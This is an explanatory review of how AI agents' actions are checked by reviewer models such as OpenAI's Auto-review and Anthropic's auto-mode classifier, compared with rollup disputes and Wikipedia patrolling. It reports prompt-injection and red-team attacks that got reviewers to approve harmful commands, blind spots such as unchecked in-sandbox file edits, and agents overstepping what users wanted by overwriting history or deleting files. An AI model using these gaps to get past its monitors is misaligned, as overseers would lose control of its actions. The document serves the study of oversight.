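### OpenAI's tests of Auto-review

OpenAI's reviewing agent, Auto-review, judges each request to go beyond the sandbox. It runs as a separate call to a model. The April 2026 tests used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Real traffic at OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions for a test, so Trębacz and colleagues combined existing test sets with synthetic ones.

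One set covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or file, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Another comes from MonitoringBench. *Introducing MonitoringBench* describes it as a collection of successful attacks by coding agents, graded by difficulty.

| Test set | What it contains | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
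| Overreach | Synthetic cases of unintended data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection | Synthetic attacks that run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| MonitoringBench, hard | Recorded attack runs | 96.1% |

The 99.3% figure excludes attacks that involve destructive deletions or data tampering. Including them lowers it to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. The lower figure is still more relevant to a company worried about deleted servers.

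The 96.1% catch rate is for whole runs, not single actions. A run counts as caught if Auto-review would reject any action in it, so a long run gives it many chances to reject one. The rejection may also come after some of the damage is done.

Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. If the users were right to approve every one, its false-alarm rate was 0.9%. But people often approve requests without reading them, so some of Auto-review's objections were probably correct.

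Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee, because people and automated attacks both misled it into approving commands. It also never sees actions inside the sandbox, which made up 93% of those in OpenAI's snapshot. The researchers don't offer Auto-review as a defence against an agent that hides its intentions, since such an agent could act inside the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied agents presumed hostile and found that monitors caught most sabotage attempts and that checking before an action was safer than checking afterwards.

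### Attacks on Anthropic's classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of a classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic examples of data leaks, so synthetic tests may make a reviewer look better than it is.

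Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked a later version of the classifier in a two-week pilot. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the seen and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

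Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points, and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% is not a rate for ordinary traffic. The ordinary rate could still be higher, because the misunderstandings about consent in the earlier test involved no attacker and were harder to catch. The combined figure also includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier.

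Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the approval system switched off, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19% with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. That is far below 99.3%, but these attacks came through a web browser and were of different kinds, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that, weeks later, a researcher used new attacks to get past auto mode in three or four out of five tries.

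### Harm that the reviewer can't see

A reviewer can only object to actions it is shown. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode with 128 requests that left the scope or the risk of the work unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. One reason was that it allows edits to files inside the project without a check, and 37% of the actions that changed anything were edits of this kind. When agents lacked the usual command for a clean-up job, they often got the same effect by editing a file.

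The classifier also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. Vague requests are common at work, though, so both figures matter to a company.

Even when a command reaches the reviewer, its text may not reveal the harm. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a script it calls. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) created 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool damages a file, and paired each with a version in which the tool is harmless. With no reviewer, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then gave one reviewing model different amounts of information.

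| What the reviewer sees | Dangerous tasks that end in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The system runs the command in a sealed container with no network, shows the reviewer what changed, and then keeps the changes or rolls them back. In a separate test of this method, the median check took 3.2 seconds. False alarms almost disappear because the reviewer no longer has to guess what the command will do. This supports the claim in GoEX that results are easier to judge than commands.

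The reviewer has to be separate from the agent. When Wu and colleagues showed the effects only to the agent and left it to undo any damage, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. They didn't test attackers who delay the harm until after the trial run, and the method can't undo anything that leaves the container.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and that an AI reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions but also objects to 1% of harmless ones. In ten days, the company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The reviewer objects to 9 of those and to about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its objections are correct. A person who spends five minutes on each objection would need about 84 hours to check all of them.

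Improving the catch rate would hardly help, because only 1 alarm in 100 would be real even if the reviewer caught all 10 harmful actions. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of real alarms to 1 in 12. Until the false-alarm rate falls that far, the people who check the alarms face the rare-target problem again, because real alarms are about as rare as the rarest targets in the 2005 baggage experiment.

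Anthropic lowers the false-alarm rate by checking actions in two stages. A quick filter flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A second check, which reasons about each flagged action before deciding, cut the flagged share to 0.4%. But the miss rate on the 52 real mistakes rose from 6.6% to 17%. At those rates, the second check would spare the company about 8,100 false alarms in the ten-day example and let one more harmful action through.

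A false-alarm rate measured on one kind of material may not apply to another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares programs that scan for prompt injections. One flagged 1.2% of harmless emails but 30% of harmless outputs from agents' tools. False alarms also add up over a task, even when the rate is low. Another program flagged only 0.9% of tool outputs but would have stopped 3.1% of tasks.

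### A supervisor that may step in once

A mistaken objection may also damage work that was going well. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often AI supervisors step in wrongly and how much damage this does. They simulated the back office of an online shop, where an AI agent issues refunds, cancels orders, adjusts stock and emails customers. A supervising model follows the run and, before each irreversible action, either lets the agent proceed or replaces the action with one of its own. It can step in only once, and must decide without being told whether the run will succeed.

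Canale and Soulis scored each intervention by restoring the simulation to the moment of the intervention and letting the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own. They took the difference between the two success rates as the effect of the intervention, and deducted five percentage points per intervention as a penalty for interrupting.

Five models supervised the same 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. The effects in the table are in percentage points and exclude the interruption penalty, which the net score includes.

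| Supervisor | Stepped in on failing runs | Effect on failing runs | Stepped in on successful runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

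The difference between the top two is too small to rank them. All five stepped in on nearly every failing run, so they differed mostly in when they stepped in and what they did.

GPT-6.1 Sol came last, although it was good at explaining failures afterwards. When it saw the whole run, knew the run had failed and could change any step, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 points when it reviewed live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make the original mistake. Canale and Soulis tested three other models both ways and found no clear gap. A company should still test a reviewer on live decisions, since one that is good at explaining old incidents may not be as good at reviewing live ones.

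Wrong interventions did almost no damage here, because the agent usually finished the task anyway. Nearly all the points lost to them came from the five-point penalty, and an interruption could do far more harm at a real company.

The test also had far more failures than ordinary work would. If only 1 run in 100 were heading for failure, and interventions on successful runs had no effect beyond the charge, Gemini would gain about 0.46 points per run from its help and lose 0.44 from its interruptions. GPT-6 Luna would gain 0.33 and lose 1.6. These estimates rest on a handful of false alarms in one simulation.

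### Reviewers that share the agent's mistakes

*ReplayRCA* contains some evidence against the concern that a reviewer might make the same mistakes as an agent built from the same model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent in 41 of the 62 failing runs, yet as supervisor it intervened in all of them and left 22 of the 25 successful runs alone.

Broader studies are less reassuring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and larger still for accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes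 become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept a share

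p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)).

Researchers used the internal activity of 15 models to tell whether each model treated a claim as true. With one method, the average correlation between two models was 0.36 if they were from the same family and 0.26 if they were from different families.

Suppose an agent accepts 10% of false claims such as "nobody uses this server", and its reviewer does the same. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would accept 10% of the false claims that the agent accepts. A reviewer from the same family, with an error correlation of 0.36, would accept 42% of them, and one from a different developer, with a correlation of 0.26, would accept 33%. A same-family reviewer that made half as many errors would accept 29%, so accuracy can matter more than a different developer. In the tests, choosing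 models from different families made little difference. In pairs from different families, both models accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% in pairs from the same family, and a second method gave a slight difference in the other direction. These models judged written claims, and the overlap in errors may be larger when one model judges another's work.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones, compared with roughly four to six for human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

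Kohli's panel of nine models decided by majority, whereas under accept-unless-challenged review a single objection can be enough. A panel would catch more errors under that rule, because each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, but all nine were wrong on the same item only 5% of the time. However, all nine were right on just 29% of the items, so acting on every objection would probably cause many more false alarms.

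### Reviewers that side with the agent

A model can also be too lenient towards an action because the model itself has just taken it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up in the conversation where they had acted. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct in the follow-up. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a prompt injection in the follow-up as in a fresh conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but as 0 in the follow-up.

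The problem depended on whether the action appeared as the model's own earlier turn. Telling a model that it had written the code, or giving it more time to reason, made little difference. Starting a new conversation for the review largely avoids the problem. Auto-review uses a separate model call, and Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might otherwise persuade it to approve.

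The bias is easy to miss in testing because it was much weaker, and often absent, when the models rated work by people or other models. If a company tests its reviewer with planted errors, some should be mistakes the same model has made, and the reviewer should see them exactly as it would at work.

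## The record of blockchain rollups and bonded claims

Optimistic rollups are the clearest long-running example of accept-unless-challenged review because the claims under review are results of a computation, so a program can settle any dispute. This also makes them an unusually favourable example. Human and AI reviewers of an agent's actions have to judge whether an action is harmful, and others may disagree with them.

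### How a program settles a dispute

Ethereum, the main chain for most rollups, is expensive to use because computers all over the network repeat every transaction. A rollup runs transactions on its own machines, publishes the data so that anyone can repeat the work, and regularly posts a claim about the result, backed by a bond. Arbitrum does this about every hour. If nobody posts a conflicting claim before the challenge window closes, Ethereum accepts the result and releases any money users have asked to withdraw. Payments within the rollup go through at once, so only withdrawals follow the held-execution rule.

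Rerunning an hour of transactions on Ethereum whenever somebody objects would take too much computation. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arbitrum's original protocol made the two sides narrow down their disagreement instead. Suppose a challenger objects to a claim that covers a million steps. The proposer must then post the result at the halfway point. If the challenger agrees with that result, the disputed step is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, only one step is left. Ethereum checks that step, and the side that was wrong loses its bond. Each side has a chess clock that runs only during its own turn, so neither can win by stalling.

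Rollup challenges work because both sides start from the same accounts and apply the same rules. Arbitrum's *BoLD*, a guide to the current system, explains that only one history is correct for anyone running the standard software. Anyone who knows that history can win a dispute, so in theory a single honest challenger can protect everyone's money.

In the original protocol, a claim covered only the final result, so an attacker could post the correct result, defend it badly on purpose and lose. Honest challengers therefore couldn't rely on a stranger who had posted the correct result, and each had to put up a separate bond. The replacement protocol, BoLD, also requires a fingerprint of every intermediate state, so nobody can post a claim and then contradict it halfway through the dispute. Honest strangers can now share one bond and make moves for each other without having to trust each other.

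### How attackers can outspend an honest challenger

An attacker who can't win a dispute on its merits can try to make it too expensive for the honest side. In an exhaustion attack, one person posts many false claims under different names. The honest side has to pay fees, and sometimes post further bonds, to answer them before its time runs out. It gets the money back after it wins, but it loses if the money runs out first. Donno (2024) says in *Fraud proofs war* that such attacks make the idea of a single honest challenger much more complicated than rollup designers first thought.

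The number of honest challengers therefore matters less than how much money they have. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) reports that the honest side needed at least 13.4% of what the attacker was willing to lose under BoLD's settings at the time, and 51% under the protocol of Optimism, another large rollup. Nehab and colleagues were promoting a rival protocol, but they took both figures from Donno, and the BoLD figure also from BoLD's makers.

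A larger bond limits how many false claims an attacker can post, but the honest side has to post a bond too. Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, calculates the best size for a simplified version of BoLD, which Shoup helped to design. If the attacker has a budget of T, the bond is B and answering one false claim costs P, the attacker can post T/B claims. The defence then costs at most

C = (T/B) × P + B.

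The cost of the defence, C, is lowest when the bond, B, equals √(TP), where T is the attacker's money and P is the cost of each answer. C is then 2√(TP). Shoup assumes that the attacker has 3 million ether (Ethereum's currency), worth about $6 billion at the price in the post, and that each answer costs 1.3 ether. The best bond is then about 2,000 ether, or $4 million, and the defence costs about 4,000 ether, or $8 million. If the attacker had four times the money, the lowest cost would only double. But a $4 million bond also keeps out any honest challenger who can't find others to share it.

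Attackers can also delay the result. Under Arbitrum's original protocol, an attacker could post one false claim and have accomplices deliberately lose to it, one after another. With ten bonds, this would have delayed the result by about 20 challenge periods, or 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore let only an approved group of well-known parties take part. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* says that anyone can now take part.

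Dave, the protocol that Nehab and colleagues propose, is much cheaper to defend but easier to delay. Shoup calculates that one false claim, with the suggested bond of 3 ether, could delay a result by 1.75 days. Users would lose about 1.4 ether in interest at a typical rate of withdrawals, but about 200 ether if everyone were trying to withdraw at once. Similarly, if a company holds its agents' actions for review, an objection that is free to file could delay an urgent repair, so the penalty for a false one should depend on the work it delays.

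### Why the window lasts about a week

The seven-day challenge window gives people time to organise against censorship. The moves in a dispute take hours, and L2BEAT, a group that tracks and rates rollups, says in *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* that the biggest misconception about the window is that it lasts seven days to allow time for those moves. If a majority of Ethereum's validators, who decide what goes into the chain, refused to record objections, a false claim would stand and the proposer could steal the rollup's money. Ordinary Ethereum accounts don't have this weakness, because nobody can move money out of them without the owner's signature.

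The remedy is for everyone else to move to a version of the network that excludes the censors. L2BEAT allows one day to detect the censorship, five to agree on the change and put it into effect, and one for the honest side to make its moves. Ethereum's fastest emergency change, in 2016, took six days. But another, after a large theft from an investment fund called the DAO, took nearly a month, according to a reply to L2BEAT's post. The seven days are a guess at how fast a large community can act, and may be too short.

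L2BEAT used to require a challenge period of at least seven days for its Stage 1 rating, which still allows a security council (a group of trusted people) to change the system immediately. It cut the minimum to five days in its *Stage 1 update*, arguing that users who already accept the risk of a bad council don't need protection from something as unlikely as a majority of validators turning hostile. The more demanding Stage 2 still requires seven days.

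| Window | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day to detect censorship by a majority, 5 to change the network, 1 for the dispute |
| 5 days | 4 days of network failure, 1 day of bribery |
| 1 to 2 days | A 12-hour network failure and a night's sleep |

The four days allowed for network failure are eight times as long as Ethereum's longest failure. The one day allowed for bribery is less convincing. L2BEAT reasons that a $14 million fee would get a transaction recorded within a day against an attacker with $100 billion. That fee is enough for one move, but by Berger and colleagues' formula, a dispute of 60 moves would need about $840 million.

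Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has argued that a challenge window of one or two days would be enough at Stage 1. If the lone challenger sleeps for eight hours after the false claim appears, and the network then fails for 12 hours, four hours of the first day remain. Buterin accepts that a day is too short for a newcomer to set up the software and trust it with a large bond, or for a council to deal with a bug. He would therefore let any council member extend the window to seven days or more. A company could similarly let a challenger who suspects a problem pause the countdown.

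Arbitrum's window was already shorter than seven days because of a configuration mistake. Arbitrum sets it at 45,818 blocks, which would last about seven days if Ethereum added a block every 13 seconds, as the developers assumed. When Ethereum changed how its validators agree on blocks in 2022, the interval fell to 12 seconds and the window shrank to 6 days and 8 hours. The developers planned to correct this in the BoLD upgrade but left the fix out, and the shorter window now meets L2BEAT's new minimum. A company that measures its window in agents' steps would likewise lose review time whenever its agents got faster.

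### Few challenges and what they show

In September 2023 Ed Felten, chief scientist of Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, said that no one had ever attempted a fraud proof on Arbitrum's main network. In 2025 Shoup still expected that there would almost never be an active challenge. This is only an expectation, and a useful count of challenges would have to separate real disputes from developers' tests.

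Kroma, a much smaller rollup, did have a challenge in 2024. Its protocol narrowed a dispute to one block of transactions and then required a mathematical proof of the error. L2BEAT's *Kroma* describes a security council that could override the result of any challenge, and warns that the protocol could fail under certain conditions. A successful challenge could therefore show that somebody was watching, but the program's decision wasn't final. Kroma shut down in June 2025.

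Optimism's history is more informative because auditors looked for faults before an attacker did. Optimism opened its disputes to everyone on 10 June 2024. Two months later, Mofi's *Upgrade Proposal #10* reported that three outside audits had found flaws in the system. One would have let an attacker defeat a correct claim by presenting a computation that ran one block too far. Another could have cost honest challengers their bonds even though the dispute ended with the right result. Nobody had exploited the flaws, and nothing that happened in those two months had revealed them.

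On 16 August the Optimism Foundation switched to a fallback in which only the foundation could propose or challenge, according to L2BEAT's *Stages update*. Users with pending withdrawals had to restart their wait, so a withdrawal made six days before the repair would take 13 days in total. Mofi, an engineer at the company that develops Optimism's software, argued that the fixes didn't need another outside audit because the fallback made bugs easy to recover from. One commenter objected that if the system often needs its fallback, users mostly rely on the honesty of trusted people, which the dispute system was supposed to make unnecessary.

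Bonds may deter cheating, but the lack of challenges might have other explanations. Until BoLD, everyone who could post a claim on Arbitrum had a reputation to protect. Proposers may also expect a security council to reverse any theft. Or perhaps few people are checking. Lee observes that attentive and lazy challengers look the same when there is no fraud, because neither has anything to post.

The record is also too short to test the models. In the example by Mamageishvili and Felten, the proposer makes one false claim in 1.1 million. At one claim an hour, that is one false claim about every 125 years, so a few years without a challenge are consistent with this prediction and many others. Three years of hourly claims come to about 26,000, fewer than the number of actions the hypothetical company's agents take in three days.

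Rollups make it easier to interpret a lack of challenges, because anyone can later rerun the computation and check whether an unchallenged claim was true. This can establish that no false claim got through, but not that anyone was checking claims before the deadline.

### Proofs that need no challenger

Some rollups avoid the problem of inattentive challengers by using validity proofs, also called zero-knowledge (ZK) proofs. The proposer posts a short mathematical proof that the result follows from the transactions and the rules. Ethereum checks the proof and can accept the result without waiting for objections.

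The main obstacle has been cost. Nehab and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it would take a supercomputer to prove a computation that an ordinary laptop could run. In 2025 Shoup estimated that proving every hourly claim on Arbitrum could cost up to $14 million a year. The estimate includes a tenfold margin for Arbitrum's heavier computations. Shoup's alternative is to produce a proof only when somebody objects. This costs very little when there are few objections, but it keeps the seven-day window and still depends on someone noticing the error. Celo's *Jello Hardfork Successfully Activates on Mainnet, Introducing OP Succinct Lite* announced a system of this kind, in which independent challengers watch the proposers. L2BEAT would like all optimistic rollups to consider moving to validity proofs.

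A validity proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes a flaw in six systems that could have let an attacker pass off mathematically impossible statements as proven. The systems generated the questions for testing a proof before fixing every part of the claim, so an attacker could change the claim afterwards. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) warns that anyone who can forge a proof can create money from nothing or steal existing money. If Ethereum accepts results immediately, nobody has time to challenge a forged proof.

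People therefore remain as a backstop. In February 2026, the security council of Scroll, a rollup that uses validity proofs, deployed an emergency fix for a bug that could have stopped results from becoming final (Scroll Security Council, *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2026-02-23*, 2026). But a council can stop a false result only if it has time to act between the proof and the payment. Shoup points out that this time must also allow for censorship of the council's response, which brings back the seven-day delay.

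AI agents can supply similar proofs for part of their work. An agent that rewrites a sorting function could attach a computer-checked proof that the new version always sorts correctly, so a reviewer wouldn't need to read the code, but the proof wouldn't show that the company wanted the function changed.

### UMA and Polymarket

Many claims have no such test. UMA runs an oracle, a service that supplies blockchains with facts about the outside world. A proposer posts an answer with a bond, and the answer stands unless someone posts a bond to dispute it within a set period, often two hours. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote on it, and those with more tokens get more votes. Voters in the majority earn rewards, and those in the minority can lose some of their tokens.

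Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, uses UMA to settle many of its markets. In one market in March 2025, people bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. UMA's voters settled it as "yes", although Ukraine and the US didn't sign a deal until the end of April. One large holder of UMA tokens reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket said the result went against its clarification of the rules, but it gave no refunds.

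A large holder, such as one with a quarter of the votes, can have more influence than its share suggests. Voters who lose money by being in the minority have a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose, even if they think it is wrong.

The other famous dispute that year was about the meaning of the word "suit". A market on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July drew more than $200 million in trading. In June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. UMA's voters settled the market as "no". Nobody disputed what he had worn, so more evidence or a longer challenge window would hardly have helped.

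In August 2025 UMA began letting only proposers on an approved list submit answers for Polymarket, though anyone could still dispute an answer. Better proposers should reduce bad answers and pointless disputes, but the change did not affect who decides the disputes that remain.

An unreliable arbiter also discourages people from objecting. Suppose a challenger risks $750 to win $375. If the arbiter upholds 95% of correct objections, a challenger with a correct objection gains about $319 on average. If it upholds only 60%, the challenger loses $75 on average. The challenger breaks even when the arbiter upholds two-thirds of correct objections, not counting the cost of the time spent checking. Someone who finds an error on a rollup with a sound dispute program can count on winning, while a challenger at UMA also has to predict the vote.

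### Arbiters for AI agents' actions

A dispute over the server deletion would be much more like the argument over the suit than a dispute over a rollup's computation. The log can prove that an agent deleted the server, and a program can check whether the agent had permission. But whether the deletion was a mistake depends on what the user meant and what other teams needed, and no program can settle that by running one step.

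Narrowing the dispute might still save time. If an agent records the state after each of 20 steps, an objector and a defender could find the first step they disagree about in at most five rounds of halving. The arbiter would then read only that step instead of the whole log. But the method relies on everything before the disputed step being sound and on the two sides agreeing on the goal. If they disagree about whether the user wanted the old servers removed at all, there is no single faulty step to find. Rerunning the agent wouldn't settle the dispute either, since it may take different steps.

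A company can also turn some questions of judgement into tests by agreeing on the conditions in advance. For instance, an agent could be allowed to delete a server only if no other system has connected to it for 30 days and someone has successfully restored its backup. A challenger could then win by showing that another system connected during those 30 days. These conditions would still let the agent delete a server that a team uses once a year to prepare its accounts, so a challenger must also be able to object even when the deletion passes every test.

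Those objections need a human arbiter with no stake in the result. A manager whose project is waiting for the deletion is a poor choice, much like a token holder who has bet on the outcome. Under held execution, the deletion can wait for the decision, but under execute-first, customers may already be without the service and the arbiter may have only minutes to decide whether to restore the old server.

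## The record of Wikipedia patrolling

Wikipedia has used execute-first review for more than 20 years without bonds or paid reviewers. Almost anyone can change an article or undo someone else's change, and other editors settle disputes. The comparison with AI agents works best when the agents edit files under version control, because earlier versions of those files are about as easy to restore as earlier versions of an article.

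### How bots and volunteers check an edit

Automatic filters make the first check, before an edit appears. They compare the edit with patterns that volunteers have written, such as a new user deleting a whole page, and can warn the editor, tag the edit for attention or refuse to save it.

Once the edit is live, a program called ClueBot NG tries to detect vandalism and revert it automatically. Administrators can switch the bot off by changing a page to "False", according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*. Patrollers look through the recent changes page, which lists every edit to every article. Other editors use watchlists to see when articles they care about change. Finally, any reader can fix an error they notice.

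Wikipedia keeps the old versions of each article, so an editor can revert a change by restoring one in a few clicks. Editors can do this at any time because an edit, unlike a withdrawal from a rollup, never has to become final. But an edit soon drops down the list of recent changes, and after that only someone who watches or reads the article is likely to see it.

### How fast damage disappears

In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) measured damage by how many times people viewed it. They examined 58 million revisions of English Wikipedia from September 2002 to October 2006. They counted a revision as damaged if someone later restored an earlier version with an edit comment that suggested a repair. They found 2.1 million incidents of damage and used server logs and traffic data to estimate the number of views before each repair.

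| Estimated views before repair | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| One at most | 42% |
| More than 100 | 11% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.75% |
| More than 10,000 | 0.06% |

The average incident drew about 90 views, so most of the harm came from the minority of incidents that were repaired slowly. Over the whole period, about 1 page view in 270 showed a damaged article, but by October 2006 the rate had risen to 1 in 150.

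These figures are approximate. In a sample that three people checked by hand, the method found 62% of the damaged revisions, and 77% of the revisions it labelled as damaged really were. It also missed any damage that nobody had repaired by the end of the study, so long-lasting damage is probably more common than the table shows.

In the most viewed incident, someone deleted all the text in the article "Message", which stayed blank for 35 hours and drew about 120,000 views. People edited that article only once every 19 days on average, and Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often an article is viewed and how often it is edited. The thousands who saw the blank page may not have included any Wikipedia editors. Similarly, the people who receive a company's alerts may not all review them, so counting every recipient as a reviewer would be a mistake.

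A quick repair can also be incomplete. In October 2005 a vandal replaced the introduction to the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with false claims about him. Someone removed the false text the next day but didn't restore the introduction, and it stayed missing until February 2006. An engineer who stops an agent's faulty script may likewise forget to put back what the script deleted.

Much of the damage was easy to recognise. Judges found nonsense in 53% of a sample of incidents and offensive text in 28%. They found misinformation in 20%, but agreed on it much less often. At least two of the three judges saw it in 62 incidents, and only one did in another 64. An agent's mistakes are more like misinformation, because a wrong but well-formed command looks normal.

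Bots came into wide use in 2006. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) measures the effect of one of them, ClueBot NG, which went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. During these outages, the time to revert bad edits almost doubled. Volunteers and other tools reverted a smaller share of edits while the bot was down but caught up later. *Recent research* (2013), in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, the Signpost, explains that most automatic reverts come within a minute and that no other tool did this early work in the bot's absence.

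Nobody planned the outages as an experiment, so vandals may have behaved differently in those weeks, but four separate outages make a coincidence less likely. Catching up later is good enough for Wikipedia because it has no deadline, but under a fixed window it would mean missed objections. In the earlier detection-time example, doubling the median objection time from 10 minutes to 20 would cut the share of harmful actions caught within 30 minutes from 70% to 52%.

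### Hoaxes that last for years

Damage that looks like a normal article can survive much longer. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 hoax articles that editors had found and deleted. Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have checked new articles as they arrive, reaching 80% within an hour and 95% within a day. They flagged 12,901 of the hoaxes and let 2,692 through, a catch rate of about 83%. The true rate is probably lower, because the data can't include hoaxes that nobody has found.

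| Time since patrol | Share of discovered hoaxes flagged by then |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |

About one in a hundred hoaxes lasted more than a year. Extending a challenge window from a day to a month would have caught only four more hoaxes in every hundred. Hoaxes that survived the first day were harder to catch, with a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year.

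Kumar and colleagues compared hoaxes that patrollers caught with successful ones, which lasted at least a month and drew at least five views a day. The successful hoaxes looked more like real articles, typically with 11 links to other articles, close to the 12 in a legitimate article, while the failed ones typically had none. The successful hoaxes were also nearly twice as long as legitimate articles. About 60% of the failed hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with 25% of the successful ones.

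Some hoaxers seem to have planted supporting evidence. Where another article already mentioned the subject, the first mention was less than an hour old when the new article was created for 24% of successful hoaxes, compared with under 5% of legitimate articles. People without accounts added many of these mentions, and they may have been the hoaxers themselves.

In another test, people saw a hoax beside a real article and had to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier scored 86% on the same pairs because it also used the author's editing history and mentions in other articles. People tended to trust good formatting. An engineer who reads only an agent's neat explanation of a server deletion has the same problem. A list of the systems still connected to the server would probably help more than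 a longer explanation.

Having many readers didn't guarantee discovery either. Hoaxes with more daily views tended to be found slightly sooner, but 24 received over 10,000 views each. One elaborate hoax, an article about a "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years before somebody exposed it in 2012.

A false sentence in a genuine article can be even harder to find. In 2005, Wikipedia's biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations for months. Kumar and colleagues had to exclude such cases because Wikipedia has no label for a single false fact. The survival times they reported may therefore not apply to false sentences in genuine articles.

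### Why volunteers bother

Patrollers aren't paid for finding errors or penalized for missing them. They probably keep looking partly because they find errors often. About 5% of the revisions in the 2007 study were damaged. If a check takes 30 seconds, as Priedhorsky and colleagues assumed, a volunteer checking revisions at random would find a damaged one about every ten minutes. If 1 agent action in 10,000 is harmful, the same volunteer would need about 83 hours to find one. Wikipedia's record is therefore weak evidence about whether unpaid people would keep checking agents' actions when errors are that rare.

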